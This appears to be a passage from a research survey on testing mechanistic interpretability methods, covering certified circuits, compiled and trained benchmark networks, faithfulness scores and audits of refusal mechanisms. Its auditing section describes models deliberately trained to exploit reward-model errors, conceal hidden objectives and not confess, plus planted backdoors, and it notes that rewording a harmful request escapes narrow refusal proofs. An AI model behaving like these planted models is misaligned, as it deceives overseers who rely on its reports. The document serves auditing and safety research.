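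In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a transformer with one layer and one attention head whose task was to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running the model on all of them is a valid proof. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism, for example that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. If the explanation of the mechanism leaves out part of what the network does, the proof has to allow for the worst case in that part, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

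One way to grade an explanation is by how short a proof it allows and how close the proven bound is to the network's true accuracy. In a comparison of 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds, shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism. The main difficulty was that many small deviations from the explanation added up, because the proof had to assume they all pushed in the same direction. Larger models have far more such deviations.

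Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output for every image in a region. Each region contains all images that differ from one of up to three test images by at most a small amount in every pixel. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a program to compute guaranteed limits on the difference between the two outputs. The search removes a component only if the program can certify that this difference stays within a tolerance across the whole region.

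| Network | Components | Largest change per pixel | Average size of certified circuits | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
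| Runway images | 8 filters | 0.005 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

(A filter is a set of weights that looks for one pattern across an image.) The ordinary circuits came from the same search, run with checks on only the test images themselves. They took less than a second to find and were slightly smaller, but most exceeded the tolerance somewhere in the region. Passing a test on a handful of images was therefore poor evidence that a circuit would also pass on other images that look the same to a person.

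The guarantee becomes less informative as the region grows, because the certified circuits grow too, and a circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little. When the researchers allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel for the digits, none of the ordinary circuits held, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

Hadad and colleagues also certify some circuits for every combination of values that the excluded components could take within the region, instead of choosing between zero and average ablation as is usual. Under certain conditions, this ensures that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, which makes it possible to prove that no smaller faithful circuit exists. Suppose that altering component $a$ breaks the network, and so does altering $b$ and $c$ together. Every faithful circuit must then contain $a$ and at least one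 of $b$ and $c$, so none can have fewer than two components. A claim such as "at least three heads are needed" requires this kind of argument. The argument proves only the minimum size, and several circuits of that size may exist.

The largest of these networks has 72 components. Phi-4-mini has 768 attention heads, besides its MLP layers, and current verification programs cannot handle models of that size. Choosing the region a proof should cover is also a problem. A small change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same, but no comparable distance covers all the ways to word a harmful request. A proof about tiny changes to the activations for "How do I build a bomb?" would not extend to the same question in Korean or inside a story, which are the cases where someone relying on the refusal mechanism would most want a guarantee.

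## Testing the methods on networks whose mechanism is known

A circuit search always returns a circuit, and nobody knows the correct circuit for a chatbot to compare it with. Researchers therefore also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they know. They count false alarms, which are parts the method names even though they play no role, and misses, which are parts that play a role but that the method leaves out. The two error rates show how far to trust the same method on an ordinary model, if the networks are similar enough.

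To test these methods, researchers can write a network's weights from a program, train a network to follow a chosen circuit, or train a hidden behaviour into an existing language model.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each position separately becomes an MLP layer. A "select" operation marks which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages a value over the marked positions. These two operations together become an attention head.

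This program computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler works out which lines depend on which, and lists every value each line can produce. It then translates each line into an MLP layer or a head, arranges these in order, and fills in the matrices. For this program, the residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

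The first MLP layer is a lookup table that writes 1 to the `is_x` entry if the token is "x". The query-key matrix of the head in the next layer gives the same score to every position up to the current one, except the start marker, which gets no attention. At the fourth position, each token so far gets a quarter of the attention. The output-value matrix reads `is_x` and writes the average, $\frac{1}{4}(1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = \frac{1}{2}$, to `frac_prevs`.

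The architecture also requires an attention layer before that MLP layer and another MLP layer after the head, but neither does anything here. The correct answer is therefore one MLP layer and one head, and a method that includes either idle layer has produced a false positive.

Compiled networks like this are too easy to interpret. Each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most weights and activations are zero. The networks also lack the normalization step that rescales the residual stream, which causes some of the apparent compensation after an ablation. A method could find the circuit by listing the components with nonzero weights, but in an ordinary model that list would include every component. Lindner and colleagues made some networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. This creates superposition,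 but idle components stay at zero.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, start from a compiled program but train a new network to carry it out. They assign each part of the program's circuit to a head or MLP layer in the new network, leave other heads unassigned, and minimise three errors together:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + L_{\text{swap}} + w\,L_{\text{strict}}$$

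The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises failures of the interchange test from causal abstraction, in which swapping the value of a program variable should give the same output as swapping the activation of its assigned network component. The third term, which the researchers added to an older method, swaps the activation of an unassigned component and penalises any change in the answer. Its weight $w$ ranged from 0.4 to 10.

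An invented example shows why the third, strict term matters. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network has an assigned component $a = 3x + 2$ and two unassigned ones, $b = x$ and $c = -x$. The network outputs $a + b + c$, which is always right. Swapping $a$ also gives the right result, because $b$ and $c$ still cancel. But swapping $b$ alone changes the answer, so the assigned circuit is not the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without the strict term often had this fault.

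InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 of which follow compiled programs. The other follows a simplified version of the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. In the paper's plotted example, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

The researchers then tested five search methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that keeps few parts while preserving the output. In an earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, neither method was clearly better. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several points between two inputs did about as well as ACDC.

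This ranking may partly reflect the benchmark itself. The networks had unusually small gradients, which could handicap gradient-based methods. The gradients may be small because the researchers trained the networks until they passed every swap test. The answer key is also imperfect, since setting unassigned components to zero sometimes changed the output. Those components may supply a constant signal that the rest of the network needs.

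### What the error rates imply

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table gives medians. Precision is the share of named edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit that the method found. Both were measured with each method limited to naming at most as many edges as the true circuit has. The last column gives an estimate of how often a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit.

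| Method | Precision | Recall | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% | 0.979 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 58% | 58% | 0.975 |
| Attribution patching, basic | 60% | 59% | 0.960 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 50% | 47% | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 50% | 36% | 0.848 |

Even the best methods therefore missed about 40% of the circuit, although their ranking scores were close to perfect. The ranking score looks better because circuits are small. In a network with 262 edges, 15 of them in the circuit, a method that scores 0.95 still ranks about 12 wrong edges above a typical right one.

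For a network of that size, ACDC's figures correspond to selecting about 12 edges, 8 or 9 of them correctly. It misses 6 or 7 of the circuit's edges and wrongly selects about 1.4% of the edges outside the circuit. An edge that ACDC selects has about a 71% chance of belonging to the circuit, compared with 2 to 3% for an edge it leaves out.

These chances depend on how rare circuit edges are. If the circuit made up only 0.57% of the edges instead of 5.7%, and the method kept the same rates of misses and false alarms, the chance that a named edge belongs to it would fall to about 19%:

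$$\frac{0.0057 \times 0.562}{0.0057 \times 0.562 + 0.9943 \times 0.014} \approx 0.19$$

A search in a large model could therefore produce mostly false positives even if it worked as well there as on the benchmark. The tester also wouldn't know the size of the true circuit. When Tan and colleagues let ACDC keep up to 10% of all edges, it found 98% of the circuit, but only 34% of the edges it kept belonged to the circuit.

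The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, because 48 InterpBench networks have the same circuits as eight others. Tan and colleagues excluded those 48, and one more because the released model was defective. When they applied the same training method to 30 further programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

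The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods mainly on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include naming the indirect object, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. Nobody has a complete answer key for these models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, the two main scores are

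$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, and a lower CMD is better. $f$ can exceed 1 because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for example by leaving out heads that favour the wrong one. Suppose a method's circuits have $f = 0$ at half the sizes and $f = 2$ at the other half. Their CPR is 1, the same as circuits that match the model perfectly, but their CMD is 1 instead of 0.

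*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark. Combining several methods gave the best CPR scores, and dropping edges whose effect changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD scores. No method was a clear winner on both. The benchmark also includes a test on InterpBench, where established methods scored 0.71 to 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44. None of the competition's new circuit methods has a score on that test, so their gains are in faithfulness, not in agreement with a known circuit.

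By September 2026, a method called MAttr led the official circuit ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, *Matryoshka attribution*, 2026). It learns an order of importance for all components by training on circuits of many sizes at once. Its score means that, averaged over sizes and tasks, its circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits are useful for strengthening a behaviour, but they reproduce the full model's behaviour poorly. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for rewarding this excess and for giving most of its weight to large circuits.

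A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared MAttr with its own method on the benchmark's public test questions. Which method led depended on the score. MAttr led in CPR, mostly because of values of $f$ above 1, but its average CMD over 12 combinations of model and task works out at about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the other method. Random rankings had scored 0.68 to 0.75 in the 2025 competition, though those ranked edges, whereas this comparison used whole components. MAttr's circuits did recover the behaviour at smaller sizes, so they were not random. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports another method with the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1.

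Neither score can replace a comparison with the known circuit. On the networks with known circuits, subnetwork probing on edges had a much better average CMD than basic attribution patching (0.047 against 0.168), but it found less of the true circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure how much removing a circuit damages its task, minus the average damage to other tasks. Their method averaged 0.48 with one fixed setting per model, and MAttr averaged 0.36. A much older procedure, which ranks heads by the effect of patching each one alone, averaged 0.47. That procedure can misrank heads when later heads compensate. In GPT-2 small, patching the heads that normally name the indirect object had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When the researchers held samples of later heads at their normal values, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the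 backups.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a language model and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores responses during training, and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective. They had the weights and the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. The result shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

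*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more systematically. It consists of 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools, so the researchers can change the tools and keep the investigator the same. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective ones used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results, perhaps because the agent also has to choose when to use a tool and how to interpret its output.

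A tool's contribution is the difference between the agent's success rate with it and without it. If an agent identified 28 of the 56 behaviours by questioning alone and 31 with an interpretability tool, the tool would have added about 5 percentage points. This difference could easily be chance if the agent examined each model only once.

Audits were also easier when developers had planted the behaviour through synthetic documents rather than demonstrations, and harder when they had trained the model more strongly against confessing. Bulut's search of weight summaries similarly depended on the planting method, finding most backdoors of one kind but none of those in adapters.

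In these games, the developers know what they trained the model to do, but not which heads or neurons do it. An auditor who discovers that a model flatters its users has established the first claim on the ladder, and questioning the model may be the easiest way to do that. Naming the component responsible would require further experiments, and the developers would have no known answer to check the result against. The advantage of ordinary questioning in AuditBench is therefore not evidence against using interpretability to test claims about components.

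### Networks that lack the mechanism

Researchers can also test a method on a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some methods still produced nearly the same pictures, so those pictures could not have explained what the network had learned.

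Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and had a language model describe the features. These descriptions predicted when a feature would be active about as well as descriptions of features from trained transformers did, and other common quality scores were similar.

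A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and later layers keep some of that information. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "bomb" in a network that has never learned anything about bombs. The feature reflects the input text, so a clear label for a feature is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

The benchmark gives another reason to be cautious about sparse autoencoders in trained models. One of its tracks tests whether a method can isolate a variable, such as the continent a city is on, and change it by a swap. In all 12 comparisons that Arad and colleagues list, raw entries of the activation vector did better on average than autoencoder features selected by the same procedure, by 1 to 12 percentage points. For the continent variable in Llama 3.1, swapping raw entries produced the expected change in 68% of cases, compared with 64% for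 autoencoder features.

New non-linear methods reached 83 to 84% on the same variable. But Sutter and colleagues had used flexible mappings to align an algorithm with untrained networks, and Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may supply the variable themselves rather than find it in the network. An obvious next test would be to run the new methods on a random network.

A random network is a weak control for claims about refusal, though, because it cannot produce a coherent refusal. A better control would be a trained network that responds fluently to the same requests but, like example network B, does not refuse them. An ordinary base model does not quite qualify, because it may already contain parts of a refusal mechanism. The tester would have to measure its refusal rate first, then check whether the method still reports a refusal component.

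### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

Success on a planted mechanism predicts success on a natural one only if the two are similar in the ways that affect the method. InterpBench assigns each step of an algorithm to whole heads or layers and trains the rest of the network not to interfere. Its networks are small and perform one task each. Refusal in chatbots, by contrast, seems to involve many layers, shares components with other behaviour, and may have backup mechanisms. A method could do well on InterpBench because the mechanisms there are discrete, but an auditor wants to test whether the natural mechanism is discrete.

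Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is still useful for ruling methods out, since a method that fails on such simple networks is unlikely to succeed on large ones. This is reasonable for most failures, but a gradient-based method that fails only because these networks have unusually small gradients may work better on other networks.

Language models with planted behaviours are more realistic in size but raise a similar problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that developers plant these behaviours through narrow further training, that results can vary greatly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit extends to behaviours that arise naturally. The censored Chinese models partly address this problem, because their developers trained the censorship for their own purposes rather than as a test. Investigators can check the facts these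 models withhold, but they have no known mechanism to compare their explanations with.

For refusal, researchers could use strict training to build several small chat models that refuse the same requests through different mechanisms. One would refuse through three chosen heads, another through either of two separate groups of heads, and a third through small contributions from many layers. A fourth would react only to dangerous words. The auditor would run the planned tests on all four without knowing which mechanism each model used. If the tests could not distinguish the first model from the others, a positive result for the ten heads in Phi-4-mini would not show that its refusal mechanism is discrete.
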